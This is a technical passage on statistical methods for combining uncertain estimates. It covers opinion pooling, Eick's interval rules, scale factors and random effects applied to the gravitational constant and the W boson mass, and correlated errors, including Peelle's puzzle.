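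Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a well-informed weather model that puts the chance of a direct hit by a hurricane at 0.1% and an ill-informed one that puts it at 20%. The average is about 10%, high enough to justify a mandatory evacuation. The logarithmic pool gives 1.6%. If 20% is just the base rate, the corrected product gives 0.1%. The uncorrected product gives 0.025%, because it treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against a hit.

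Averaging probabilities has a further problem, which Elkin and Pettigrew report from several earlier authors. Suppose you would adopt expert A's probability if you heard only from A, and expert B's if you heard only from B. Then you can't also plan to adopt a weighted average of the two whenever you hear from both, unless you are sure that they will agree. The proof is short:

1. Call the two probabilities A and B, and let the weight on A be w, somewhere between 0 and 1.
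2. Once you know A, your probability is A. It must also equal the average of wA + (1 − w)B over everything B might still say. This is possible only if your expectation of B, given A, is A.
3. By the same argument, your expectation of A, given B, is B.
4. The expected value of A × B is therefore equal to the expected value of A² and also to that of B². The expected value of (A − B)² is then zero, so A and B never differ.

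The argument doesn't count against averaging raw instrument readings, because its first assumption fails there. Someone with any background knowledge would not adopt a single raw reading unchanged.

### Where the weights come from

In inverse-variance weighting, each source's stated uncertainty determines its weight. The literature on opinion pooling mostly leaves the weights to whoever does the pooling. According to Dietrich and List, a group that wants to be accurate should give more weight to its more competent members, while a group that wants a fair compromise might give everyone the same weight regardless of competence.

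Linear pooling must also give each person the same weight for every event, even though people know more about some events than others. Otherwise the combined probabilities can be incoherent. For example, if a group uses Ann's 80% for the probability of rain and Ben's 70% for the probability of no rain, the two add up to 150%.

Elkin and Pettigrew describe three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give 50%. If the third doesn't work on polio and gets half the weight of each of the others, the result is 46%. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that people who are equally capable and have the same evidence must get equal weights, because a disagreement alone doesn't show who is the better judge. Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, where the disagreement does show that the colleague is not an equally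 good judge.

Weights can also come from a track record. Suppose two people with equal weights bet on horses, and one gave 80% to yesterday's winner while the other gave it 20%. By a theorem of Howard Raiffa's, the group's linear pool follows Bayes' rule only if each person's weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to what happened. Their weights become 80% and 20%. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* mentions two simpler methods, setting weights by the experts' answers to test questions or by the experts' rank. With three ranked experts, the weights would be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

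Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a forecaster can learn good weights by adjusting them a little after each outcome. Over T forecasts, the total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than the square root of T, so the shortfall per forecast shrinks towards zero. Learning good weights can take many outcomes. De Carvalho and colleagues estimated weights for four experts who had predicted how often a device would survive a test, with average predictions from 70% to 95%. After nine successes in ten trials, one version of the method still gave each expert between 23% and 27% of the weight.

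Weights can also correct for how people express their confidence. In simulations with yes/no questions, Tammet and colleagues multiplied each source's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) by a weight and added the results. The best weight was 1 for independent evidence, ½ when both sources had seen the same observation, and 2 when both stated only half the log-odds that their evidence justified.

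De Carvalho and colleagues also examine a proposal to choose the powers in the logarithmic pool so that the combined distribution is as spread out as possible, to avoid overstating what is known. For normal distributions, this reverses the certainty property by always giving all the weight to the source with the largest variance, even if that source is wholly uncertain. In the HIV example, the pooled estimate was 24%, from a single study, whereas their other methods gave between 12% and 16%.

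Most of these methods assign a weight to each person rather than to that person's knowledge of the question at hand. An expert with an excellent record therefore keeps full weight even on a case they know nothing about. Under linear pooling, their uninformed answer pulls the result as strongly as an informed one would.

### Eick's two functions for probability intervals

Eick's probability intervals avoid this problem, because the width of each interval [a, b] reflects what the source knows about the case at hand. One of his two combining functions is for clues that come from different evidence. It uses Dempster's rule, a method for merging degrees of belief. A clue [a, b] assigns a belief of a to "true" and 1 − b to "false", and leaves b − a uncommitted. The function multiplies the beliefs of two clues, discards the share K in which one clue supports "true" and the other "false", and rescales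 the rest:

K = a₁(1 − b₂) + a₂(1 − b₁)

lower end = (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₁a₂) ÷ (1 − K)

upper end = b₁b₂ ÷ (1 − K)

Eick's function for clues that interpret different evidence combines two clues of [0.9, 1] into [0.99, 1]. The function for clues that interpret the same evidence gives [0.925, 0.975], which has the same midpoint as each clue but half the width. For the medical tests that returned 70–80% and 80–90%, the function for different evidence gives 92–94%, somewhat less than the 98% Eick had suggested as sensible.

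By Eick's own count, neither function meets every requirement:

| Requirement | Different evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More certain clues get more weight | no | yes |
| 2. Very uncertain clues change little or nothing | yes | yes |
| 3. More clues give more certainty | yes | yes |
| 4. Order makes no difference | yes | only for fairly narrow intervals |
| 5. Certainty is final | no | yes |
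| 6. Suited to its own kind of evidence | yes | yes |

The function for different evidence fails the first requirement on Eick's own test case. The clues [0.5, 0.9] and [0.40, 0.41] should combine to something close to 0.41, but the midpoint is 0.55. It fails the fifth requirement because an exact probability of 0.4 and a clue of [0.2, 0.3] combine to exactly 0.2, the lowest probability either clue allows. Both failures come from treating 0.5 as neutral, so that a clue below 0.5 counts as evidence against the claim even if the base rate is lower still.

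The function for the same evidence handles both cases well. It puts the first midpoint at 0.41 and leaves the exact 0.4 unchanged. But when intervals are wide, the result depends on the order in which they are combined. The clues [0, 0.8], [0.2, 1] and [0.9, 1] give a midpoint of 0.89 if the first two are combined first, and 0.86 if the last two are.

Using these functions correctly also requires knowing which clues share evidence. In Eick's weather program example, three rules for rain give the intervals [0.35, 0.86], [0.48, 0.89] and [0.20, 0.90]. The function for different evidence merges them into [0.67, 0.84]. But the first two rules both use the humidity, and if they are treated as the same evidence, with only the third as separate, the result is [0.59, 0.76].

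### The rules side by side

The table below covers the rules for combining estimates of a quantity, with equal weights in the two pools, and two corrections for disagreement. The scale factor increases the standard uncertainty when Q exceeds N − 1, its average for N sources. Random-effects weighting uses this excess to estimate an extra variance, which it adds to each source's own variance. Both corrections compare Q with N − 1, so even a wholly uncertain source changes them by raising N.

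All the rules satisfy range and symmetry. They also satisfy continuity, except where two completely certain sources disagree or where the intervals being intersected stop overlapping. All satisfy monotonicity except random-effects weighting, which can violate it when there are more than two sources. The last column shows whether a program that stores only a value and an uncertainty gets the same result regardless of the order in which it combines the estimates.

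"Weak" means the result never moves the wrong way but may not move at all. "Pairs" means the property holds, at least weakly, for two sources but can fail for more. The median has no standard formula for its uncertainty, so four of its cells are empty.

| Rule | Certainty | Ignorance | Composition | Support | Resolution | Sufficiency | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
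| Virtual sampling | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scale factor | yes | value only | weak | yes | weak | yes | no |
| Random effects | pairs | no | pairs | yes | pairs | yes | no |
| Plain average | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Median | no | no | – | – | – | – | no |
| Intersecting intervals | weak | yes | weak | weak | no | no | yes |
| Covering intervals | no | no | weak | no | weak | no | yes |
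| Linear pool | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Logarithmic pool | yes | value only | yes | no | no | no | no |

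## What is done when instruments disagree by more than their stated errors allow?

When Q comes out far above N − 1, its average for N sources, either something improbable has happened or at least one stated uncertainty is too small. Physicists and statisticians can rarely tell from the numbers alone which source is at fault. They can enlarge every stated uncertainty by the same factor, add the same extra variance to every source, or let each source's uncertainty grow separately. These methods give different combined uncertainties and often different combined values, and they differ in how they treat a source that is far from the rest or provides no information.

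### One factor for every uncertainty

In the 2024 edition of its review, the Particle Data Group starts with the inverse-variance average and compares Q with N − 1. If Q is no larger and the editors know of no problem with the data, they publish the average as it stands. If Q is very much larger, they may publish no average, or replace the calculated uncertainty with an educated guess. Between these extremes they multiply the uncertainty of the average by the scale factor:

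S = √(Q ÷ (N − 1))

The editors reason that a large Q probably means at least one experiment's stated error is too small. They don't know which one, so they assume that all the stated errors are too small by the same factor, S. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by S divides Q by S², which brings it down to exactly N − 1.

Suppose two sources report 0 ± 1 and 4 ± 1. The average is 2, with a standard uncertainty of 0.71. Q is 8 and N − 1 is 1, so S is 2.83 and the uncertainty becomes 2.0, half the distance between the two values. The editors note that their procedure always gives roughly half the distance when two equally precise results disagree.

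Scaling never changes the combined value, because a common factor cancels out of the weights. Readers who disagree with the correction can undo it by dividing the published uncertainty by S. A large S also shows them that the experiments conflict. Atomic physicists follow the same practice. *171Yb Reference Data* (Kroeze, Kristensen and Pucher, 2026), a compilation for one isotope of ytterbium, lists the factor beside every average whose inputs disagree. Eleven papers have measured one of the constants, and a single precise result, whose accuracy other physicists have questioned, dominates the average. Without that result, the others still disagree enough to need a factor of 1.8.

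With few sources, S is a rough estimate. *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data* (Trassinelli and Maxton, 2024) describes a Bayesian version that treats the common factor as unknown. It gives the same combined value but multiplies S by a further √((N − 1)/(N − 3)), which increases the uncertainty by 7% with sixteen sources and 73% with four. With three or fewer, the uncertainty is not finite, so the ± 2.0 in the example above is optimistic by this standard.

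The Particle Data Group also uses weights of 1/σ instead of 1/σ², though only in its diagrams. For some conflicting measurements it draws an "ideogram", which gives each result a bell curve with an area proportional to 1/σ and adds the curves together. The centre of gravity of the combined curve is the average with weights of 1/σ. The editors call this choice somewhat arbitrary, but say it may be appropriate when some experiments have seriously understated their systematic errors, meaning errors that repeating the measurement doesn't average away. In the earlier example, where the fine temperature sensor's standard deviation is really 3 °C and not the stated 1 °C, weights of 1/σ give the average a variance of 4.44 instead of 5.92, because the sensor with the smallest stated uncertainty gets a smaller share of the weight.

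A scale factor does not identify which experiments are wrong. The Particle Data Group's editors cite the physicist Barry Taylor, who compared several procedures for handling inconsistent data. Sometimes the outlier is wrong, and sometimes the main body of results is wrong and the outlier is right. Taylor found that the second case is not infrequent, that it is hard for one procedure to handle both, and that the choice of data matters more than the choice of procedure. The group therefore puts most of its effort into selecting data, sometimes with the help of outside experts, and it admits that its criteria for a "more reliable" result can be quite subjective.

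### Sixteen values of the gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, G, is hard to measure because the attraction between objects small enough for a laboratory is so weak. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) bases its 2022 value on sixteen measurements that disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. The recommended value is (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², according to *Newtonian constant of gravitation*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The uncertainty is this large because CODATA, the data committee of the International Science Council, multiplied all sixteen stated uncertainties by 3.9.

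Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, puts Q for these measurements at 195.7, when its average should be 15, which would make the scale factor 3.61. CODATA's figure is a little higher because CODATA picks the factor that brings every measurement within two of its enlarged standard deviations of the average. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) objects to this criterion. Even when sixteen measurements are perfectly consistent, there is a 53% chance that at least one lies more than two standard deviations away, so forcing all of them inside that limit tends to enlarge the uncertainties too much.

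CODATA has also changed its criterion over time. For the 1998 edition, it chose a factor of 37 so that one extreme measurement would lie about four final standard deviations from the recommended value. The 2010 edition, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), had eleven values, one of them 10.8 standard deviations from the average. It multiplied every uncertainty by 14 so that the lowest and highest values would differ from the recommended value by about twice its uncertainty. The final uncertainty depended partly on the committee's judgment about what to tell readers.

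Another way to handle a disagreement is to repeat one of the experiments. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, did this with an apparatus from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. The apparatus's earlier result was among the highest of the sixteen. In the balance, four masses hang from a thin metal ribbon inside a ring of four larger masses. The experimenters can measure how far the ribbon twists as the masses attract each other, or calculate the force from the voltage needed to hold the ribbon still.

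Stephan Schlamminger worried that he might steer the result towards the French one. According to NIST, a colleague therefore altered the recorded weights of some masses by a secret number and sealed that number in an envelope, which Schlamminger opened at a conference in July 2024. After two more years of analysis, the team published a value of 6.67387. Its uncertainty is 0.0057%, or about 0.00038, according to Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026).

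NIST says that the new value is 0.0235% below the French one. CODATA lists the French result as 6.67554 ± 0.00016, which makes the gap 0.025%, about four times the combined uncertainty of the two results. The same balance has therefore produced incompatible results in two laboratories. The new value is much closer to CODATA's recommended value, about one combined standard deviation below it.

The NIST measurements also disagreed among themselves. The team used both methods with copper masses and then with sapphire ones. Copper gave 6.67402 with the ribbon free to twist and 6.67364 with the voltage applied. Sapphire gave 6.67364 and 6.67264. Kumar calculates a Q of 25 for the four values, allowing for the errors they share, when the expected value is 3. The team included this scatter in the final uncertainty as "dark uncertainty", physicists' term for error that shows up only as disagreement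 between results. The new result therefore has a larger uncertainty than the French one, even though the team had identified several effects that earlier work overlooked, such as forces from gas left in the vacuum chamber.

A common scale factor would hide a pattern in these four numbers. The free ribbon gave the higher value with both materials, by 57 parts per million for copper and 150 for sapphire. Kumar reasons that the two gaps should be equal if one method misjudged forces by a fixed percentage. If a small constant twisting force was present instead, the gap should be about 2.2 times larger for sapphire, whose lighter masses pull less than half as hard. A constant twisting force of about 1.9 piconewton-metres fits the data much better. Kumar can't identify the cause, but proposes varying the distance between the masses, which would change the gap if the force is constant.

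The new measurement can also be used to test whether the old enlarged uncertainties were reasonable. Kumar removed the French result from the sixteen, because it came from the same apparatus as the new measurement, and fitted a common factor of 2.97 to the other fifteen. If all the uncertainties are as stated, a vector of four values as far from the old average as NIST's would occur about once in 80 million tries. If every uncertainty is 2.97 times larger, including those of the four NIST values, it would occur 38% of the time. If only the old uncertainties are enlarged, it would still occur only about once in four million tries. The test therefore supports the factor only if we assume that NIST also understated its errors. The scatter among the four NIST values, which would take a factor of 2.89 to explain, is some evidence that it did.

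### The same extra variance for every source

Random-effects weighting starts from another guess about what went wrong. It assumes that each source has an additional error of its own, and that these errors all come from one distribution with variance τ². A source's total variance is then σ² + τ², and its weight is

w = 1 ÷ (σ² + τ²)

In medicine, τ² usually stands for real differences between trials. A physical constant has only one value, so when measurements of one are combined, τ² stands for unrecognised experimental errors.

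The most common estimate of τ² uses Q. Costello and Watts (2023), in *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results*, give the formula, which comes from the average of Q when the extra errors exist. With P for the sum of the precisions and R for the sum of their squares,

τ² = (Q − (N − 1)) ÷ (P − R/P)

Statisticians call this a moment estimate, and normally set it to zero if it is negative. For 0 ± 1 and 4 ± 1, P and R are both 2, so τ² is (8 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 7. Each source's variance rises from 1 to 8, and the average becomes 2 ± 2.0. The scale factor gave the same result, as it always does when all the stated uncertainties are equal.

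The two methods give different results when the stated uncertainties are unequal. For estimates of 0 ± 1 and 4 ± 2, scaling keeps the combined value at 0.8 and increases its uncertainty from 0.89 to 1.6. The other method adds the moment estimate of τ², 5.5, to each variance, which raises them from 1 and 4 to 6.5 and 9.5. The less certain source's share of the weight rises from 20% to 41%, and the combined value becomes 1.6 ± 2.0.

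Random-effects weighting thus makes the weights more equal, and it approaches the plain average as τ² grows. No source can have a weight above 1/τ², however small its stated uncertainty, so an experimenter can't outweigh everyone else by taking a million readings with one instrument. The drawback is that disagreement anywhere in the data takes weight away from the best source. Suppose two poor instruments both read 0 ± 5 and a good one reads 5 ± 1. Q is slightly below 2, so τ² is zero and the combined value is 4.6. If the good instrument reads 7 instead, τ² is 10.8 and the combined value falls to 4.2. Raising one reading has lowered the combined value, which violates Hamburger's monotonicity property.

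### The mass of the W boson

The W boson is one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. In 2022 the CDF group, which analysed data from an American particle collider, measured its mass as 80.433 ± 0.009 GeV. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts 80.357 ± 0.006 GeV. Costello and Watts put the gap at 6.8 standard deviations, well above the five that particle physicists normally require for a discovery. The CDF value was also 3.7 standard deviations above the Particle Data Group's average of 80.377 ± 0.012 GeV. In 2023 a precise measurement by the ATLAS group agreed with both the prediction and the average.

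Costello and Watts argue that these gaps look so large because the usual calculation ignores variation between experiments. They estimate that variation from the earlier measurements and add it to the uncertainty of the gap. With this added, CDF's result no longer differs significantly from the prediction or the average. Whether the gap is significant depends on the size of τ. Using the stated uncertainties, the gap from the prediction falls below five standard deviations when τ is about 0.011 GeV, slightly more than CDF's own error. It falls below two when τ is about 0.037 GeV, four times CDF's own error.

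Costello and Watts also object to the scale factor in general:

- If the missing errors come from many small causes, they add to the known errors. Multiplying the known errors by a factor doesn't describe this.
- Changing the experiments' uncertainties until Q equals N − 1 adjusts the data to fit the model.
- A large Q is evidence that the model of a single common mean is wrong, so the analyst should replace the model.
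- Experiments always differ in small ways, so variation between them should be the default assumption.

The objection about adjusting the data also applies to random effects, since the moment estimate is the value of τ² that makes the observed Q equal to its average. The objection about adding errors is an empirical claim, and the evidence from the gravitational constant is slightly against it. Kumar fitted both models to the sixteen measurements, as well as a combination of the two and a model in which the real uncertainty is proportional to a power of the stated one. By a standard criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters, the common factor did best and the common added variance did worst, though the margin was modest. Kumar warns that this doesn't show that laboratories' errors multiply.

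Costello and Watts's combined mass is almost the same as the Particle Data Group's, with the same uncertainty. The two approaches differ mainly in their predictions for the next experiment. If the stated uncertainties are complete, new results should cluster tightly around the average, and a distant one is a sign of new physics or a mistake. If τ is large, new results should scatter widely, so a distant one is unremarkable.

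Costello and Watts assume that the extra error is the same for CDF as for older and less precise experiments. They reason that it is the sum of many small differences in equipment, calibration and analysis, which cross-checks can't find one by one, and that this sum should be about as large in every experiment. This reasoning doesn't cover a single large mistake in one experiment. It also doesn't fit measurements whose precision has improved over decades, and Costello and Watts accept this in practice. When they took every W measurement in the Particle Data Group's listing, the values failed a test for a normal distribution. They then split the measurements by statistical error, which roughly separated the newer from the older ones, and preferred the average of the more precise group.

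The method doesn't enlarge every uncertainty. For the electron's mass, Costello and Watts's estimate of the extra variance was slightly below zero, and they kept the Particle Data Group's average unchanged.

### Stated uncertainties as lower bounds

Scaling blames every source equally, and random effects give every source the same extra variance. Trassinelli and Maxton recommend a method by the physicist Devinderjit Sivia that lets the data decide which source to doubt. It treats each stated uncertainty as the smallest the true one could be:

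1. For each source, assume that the true standard deviation can be anything from the stated σ upwards, with larger values less likely.
2. Average the bell curves for all those standard deviations. The result is a curve with the same centre and much longer tails.
3. Multiply the curves of all the sources together. The highest point is the combined value, and the sharpness of the peak gives the uncertainty.

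In one version, the probability of a given true standard deviation falls with its square. If d is the distance between a source's reading and a candidate for the true value, the averaged curve is proportional to

(1 − e^(−d²/2σ²)) ÷ d²

A normal curve falls so steeply that a distant source can drag the combined value a long way. This curve falls only as 1/d², so a source's pull is strongest at a distance of about 2.2 of its stated standard deviations and weakens beyond that. In effect, the method treats a large distance as evidence that the source's true uncertainty is large. Trassinelli and Maxton prefer a version with even longer tails.

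Suppose two sources report 0 ± 1 and a third reports a higher value, also ± 1. The table shows the combined value as the third value rises.

| Third report | Inverse variance | Lower-bound model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.20 |

The combined value falls as the report rises from 3 to 10, so the lower-bound model lacks monotonicity, by design. Hamburger's property assumes that a higher reading is always evidence for a higher value, but a reading very far from the rest may be better evidence of a faulty instrument. A rule that resists outliers has to give up this property, at least when the alternative is a weighted average with fixed weights.

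Trassinelli and Maxton tested the method on simulated readings around a true value of 1, with one very confident outlier at about 1.5. Inverse-variance weighting gave 1.166 ± 0.019. The scale factor raised the uncertainty to 0.054 but did not change the estimate, which was still three enlarged standard deviations from the true value. Their preferred version gave 1.018 ± 0.047. They also used real data, CODATA's 1998 values for the gravitational constant, which included one very precise value far above the others. Physicists later found a large systematic error in that value. With it included, inverse-variance weighting and the scale factor give 6.6827 ± 0.0063. The lower-bound method gives 6.6736 ± 0.0008, less than one standard deviation from the value that CODATA recommends today.

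The method gives a larger uncertainty than needed when nothing is wrong with the data. On simulated data with correct uncertainties and no outlier, the preferred version gave 0.047, against 0.022 for the standard formula. The method also gives a result close to the majority of the measurements, which is a mistake in Taylor's other case, where the majority is wrong.

When the sources split into two groups, the final curve can have two peaks. For example, 0 ± 1 and 10 ± 1 produce equal peaks near 0.4 and 9.6. If one source's uncertainty is 0.99 instead of 1, its peak becomes the higher one. The combined value therefore doesn't vary continuously with the stated uncertainties, and it jumps by about nine units depending on which source's uncertainty is slightly smaller. Trassinelli and Maxton found two clear peaks for the proton's radius and say that any single average is inappropriate there.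 They advise looking at the whole curve, which their software plots.

### Adding a source that knows nothing

The scale factor passes Hamburger's ignorance test for the combined value but fails it for the combined uncertainty. The sources 0 ± 1 and 4 ± 1 combine to 2 ± 2.0. If someone adds a report of 2 ± 10, Q stays at 8, but N − 1 rises from 1 to 2. S falls from 2.83 to 2, and the combined uncertainty falls to 1.4. The new source adds almost no information but reduces the uncertainty by nearly a third. Increasing its stated error further doesn't help, because N − 1 counts every source equally, however uncertain it is.

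The Particle Data Group has a rule that repairs this. When uncertainties vary widely, it calculates S only from experiments whose uncertainty is below

3 × √N × (the standard uncertainty of the average)

The editors introduced the cutoff for a related reason. Imprecise experiments barely affect the average, but they can contribute a lot to Q and obscure a conflict between the precise ones. In the example, the cutoff is 3 × √3 × 0.705, or about 3.7. The ± 10 source stays in the average but is left out of the calculation of S, and the combined uncertainty is 2.0 again.

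The editors call their choice of cutoff arbitrary, and it makes the combined uncertainty jump. If the vague source at 2 has a stated error of ± 3.5, it counts towards S and the combined uncertainty is 1.4. If its stated error is ± 3.7, it doesn't count, and the combined uncertainty is 2.0.

Random-effects weighting also fails the test if τ² comes from the moment estimate. Adding a source at 2 with unlimited uncertainty leaves Q, P and R unchanged but raises N − 1, so τ² falls from 7 to 6 and the combined uncertainty falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The combined value can also change, because τ² affects the weights. When a source with unlimited uncertainty is added to 0 ± 1 and 4 ± 2, τ² falls from 5.5 to 3 and the combined value moves from 1.63 to 1.45, whatever the added source's value.

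Another method, restricted likelihood, uses the τ² that makes the observed differences between the sources most probable. A source with unlimited uncertainty could have given any value whatever τ² is, so it provides no information about τ². The estimate therefore returns to 7 as that source's uncertainty grows. The lower-bound model passes for a similar reason, since a very uncertain source multiplies the final curve by a nearly flat one.

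The table gives the combined uncertainty under each rule. The combined value is 2 throughout.

| Rule | 0 ± 1 and 4 ± 1 | With 2 ± 10 added | With 2 ± unlimited added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Scale factor, no cutoff | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Scale factor with cutoff | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Random effects, moment estimate | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Random effects, restricted likelihood | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
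| Lower-bound model | 2.72 | 2.67 | 2.72 |

The estimator that Costello and Watts use for the W boson does worst. It takes the plain variance of the values and subtracts the plain average of the sources' own variances. For the first two sources this is 8 − 1 = 7. With 2 ± 10 added, it is 4 − 34 = −30. Costello and Watts replace a negative result with zero only if the values also fail a test for a normal distribution. Otherwise they conclude that the stated uncertainties are too large, or the experiments too few, to estimate the variation. Adding one imprecise source can therefore make a usable estimate unusable, which is a strong reason to group experiments by precision before using this method.

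The example is arguably unfair to the moment estimate, because a source whose typical error really is 10 would land within 1 of the true value only about 8% of the time. If it lands one of its own standard deviations from the centre, it adds 1 to both Q and N − 1, and the estimate of τ² stays at 7. Its average contribution to Q is 1, so an imprecise instrument with a correctly stated error does not shift the estimate on average. It still adds noise, because the estimate is 6 if the instrument lands at the centre and 10 if it lands two standard deviations away.

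The reply doesn't justify using the scale factor without its cutoff. With a vague source one standard deviation from the centre, Q is 9 and N − 1 is 2, which gives S = 2.12 and a combined uncertainty of 1.5, still well below 2.0. The reply also doesn't apply to people. An expert who knows nothing about a quantity is likely to repeat a conventional figure or pick something in the middle of the published estimates, and then attach a wide margin to it, rather than draw a number at random from a wide distribution. Reviewers do much the same when they enter a neutral value with a huge standard error for a missing group of patients. These values are chosen to be near the centre, so treating them as evidence of agreement makes the reported uncertainty too small.

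## What changes when sources share errors?

Shared errors are hard to notice because they make sources agree. If a technician calibrates two thermometers against the same faulty standard, both read too high or both too low. Two experts who learned from the same data tend to be wrong in the same direction. Q can't detect shared errors because it measures only disagreement. If every pair of sources has the same correlation r and all have the same uncertainty, Q averages (1 − r)(N − 1), so sources with a large shared error look unusually consistent.

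The *covariance* of two unbiased sources is the average product of their errors. Their *correlation* is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose each thermometer has its own random error with variance 1, and the standard adds a shared error with variance 3. Each thermometer then has a total variance of 4, the covariance is 3 and the correlation is 0.75.

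### Weights for two correlated sources

With covariance c, the variance of a weighted average gains a third term:

V(α) = (1 − α)²σ₁² + α²σ₂² + 2α(1 − α)c

Here α is again the weight on the coarse source. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = (σ₁² − c) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

combined variance = (σ₁²σ₂² − c²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

When c is zero, these formulas reduce to the inverse-variance formulas. For uncertainties of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9, c is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8. The coarse source gets a weight of −0.8 ÷ 1.4 = −0.57, the fine source gets 1.57, and the combined variance is 0.76 ÷ 1.4 = 0.54. If the fine source's estimate is 0 and the coarse source's is 1, the combined value is −0.57, which is below both estimates.

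The table shows how the result depends on the correlation.

| Correlation | Weight on the coarse source | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | −0.94 | 0.08 |

When the correlation between the two sources' errors reaches σ₁/σ₂, here 0.5, the coarse source adds nothing to the combined estimate, even if it agrees perfectly with the fine one, so Hamburger's support property fails. At higher correlations, the coarse source's weight is negative and the variance of the combined estimate falls again.

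Steinhardt and Jagadeesan were unsure whether dependent errors justify their preference for weights closer to 1/σ. With two sources and known uncertainties, any positive correlation lowers the less certain source's optimal weight below its inverse-variance share, whereas weighting by 1/σ gives that source more than this share.

For more than two sources, the variances and covariances go into a square table called the covariance matrix, C, with the variances on the diagonal. The best weights are proportional to the numbers u that solve C × u = (1, 1, …, 1), and the combined variance is one divided by the sum of these numbers. In the two-source example, the equations are u₁ + 1.8u₂ = 1 and 1.8u₁ + 4u₂ = 1. They give u₁ = 2.89 and u₂ = −1.05, which sum to 1.84. The weights are therefore 1.57 and −0.57, and the combined variance is 1 ÷ 1.84 = 0.54.

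### Why the answer can lie outside both readings

In the example, the coarse source's error is on average 1.8 times the fine source's error, plus independent noise. If the fine source reads 1 too high, the coarse source probably reads about 1.8 too high. So when the coarse source reads higher than the fine one, both are probably too high. The best estimate of the fine source's error is 0.57 times the gap between the readings, and subtracting it from the fine reading gives −0.57.

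Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, simulated five million pairs of estimates with a correlation of 0.9. The true value lay between the two estimates in only about 14% of pairs, compared with half when errors are independent. For normal errors with a correlation of 0.9 and uncertainties of 1 and 2, the truth lies beyond the more precise estimate 74% of the time and beyond the less precise one 12% of the time. Requiring the combined estimate to lie between the two would therefore exclude the most likely place for the truth.

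The best combination therefore lacks Hamburger's range property by definition. It also lacks Hamburger's monotonicity property, because raising the coarse reading by 1 lowers the combined value by 0.57. Certainty fails too. If the coarse source's standard deviation falls from 3 to 2 while the correlation stays at 0.9, its weight goes from −0.37 to −0.57, which moves the combined value further from the coarse reading.

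### A useless reading that still helps

As the coarse source's standard deviation grows without limit, with the correlation still at 0.9, its weight shrinks towards zero, so any fixed reading eventually stops affecting the combined value. But the combined variance is 0.37 when that standard deviation is 3 and falls towards 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while the fine source alone has a variance of 1. Hamburger's ignorance property therefore fails for the combined uncertainty.

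Noise-cancelling headphones rely on this effect. A microphone on the outside picks up aeroplane engine noise and almost none of the music, so it is useless as a source of music. But the noise it records closely matches the noise that reaches the ear, so the electronics can subtract it.

When the errors are perfectly correlated, the subtraction removes them exactly. Jones, Finn and Hengartner (2006), in *Regression with Strongly Correlated Data*, found this while reconstructing the state of hot plasmas from magnetic measurements with shared turbulence noise. If one reading is the true value plus noise and the other is the true value plus twice the same noise, then doubling the first reading and subtracting the second gives the true value. This fails when the two sources have equal uncertainties, because identical errors produce identical readings and the second reading adds no information.

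The effect occurs only if the worse source contains a magnified copy of the same error. If a source gets worse because its own independent noise grows, its correlation with the others falls towards zero, and the usual ignorance property holds again. An expert who knows nothing about a quantity is rarely like the microphone, because their guess may be poor for reasons unrelated to another expert's mistakes.

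### Peelle's pertinent puzzle

Physicists who compile nuclear data unexpectedly got negative weights. In 1987, R. W. Peelle of Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote a memo about two measurements of the same quantity, 1.5 and 1.0. Each had an independent error of 10%, and the two shared a further error of 20%. The standard deviations are 0.34 and 0.22, and the covariance is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The formula gives the higher reading a weight of −0.24, and the combined value is 0.88 ± 0.22. Peelle asked under what conditions this would be a reasonable answer.

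Hanson, Kawano and Talou (2004), in *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle's pertinent puzzle and its resolution*, describe such a case. Suppose the detector's background signal grows steadily with time, and the experimenters subtract an estimate of it from each measurement. If the background was 1.5 times as large during the first measurement as during the second, an error in the estimate shifts the first result 1.5 times as much. The higher first reading then suggests that the experimenters subtracted too little from both, and 0.88 is correct.

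The answer changes if the shared error is in the calibration, which multiplies both readings by the same unknown factor. Both readings are of the same quantity, so the factor shifts them equally and can't explain the gap between them. Hanson and colleagues tried three versions of this model, which gave averages between 1.18 and 1.25.

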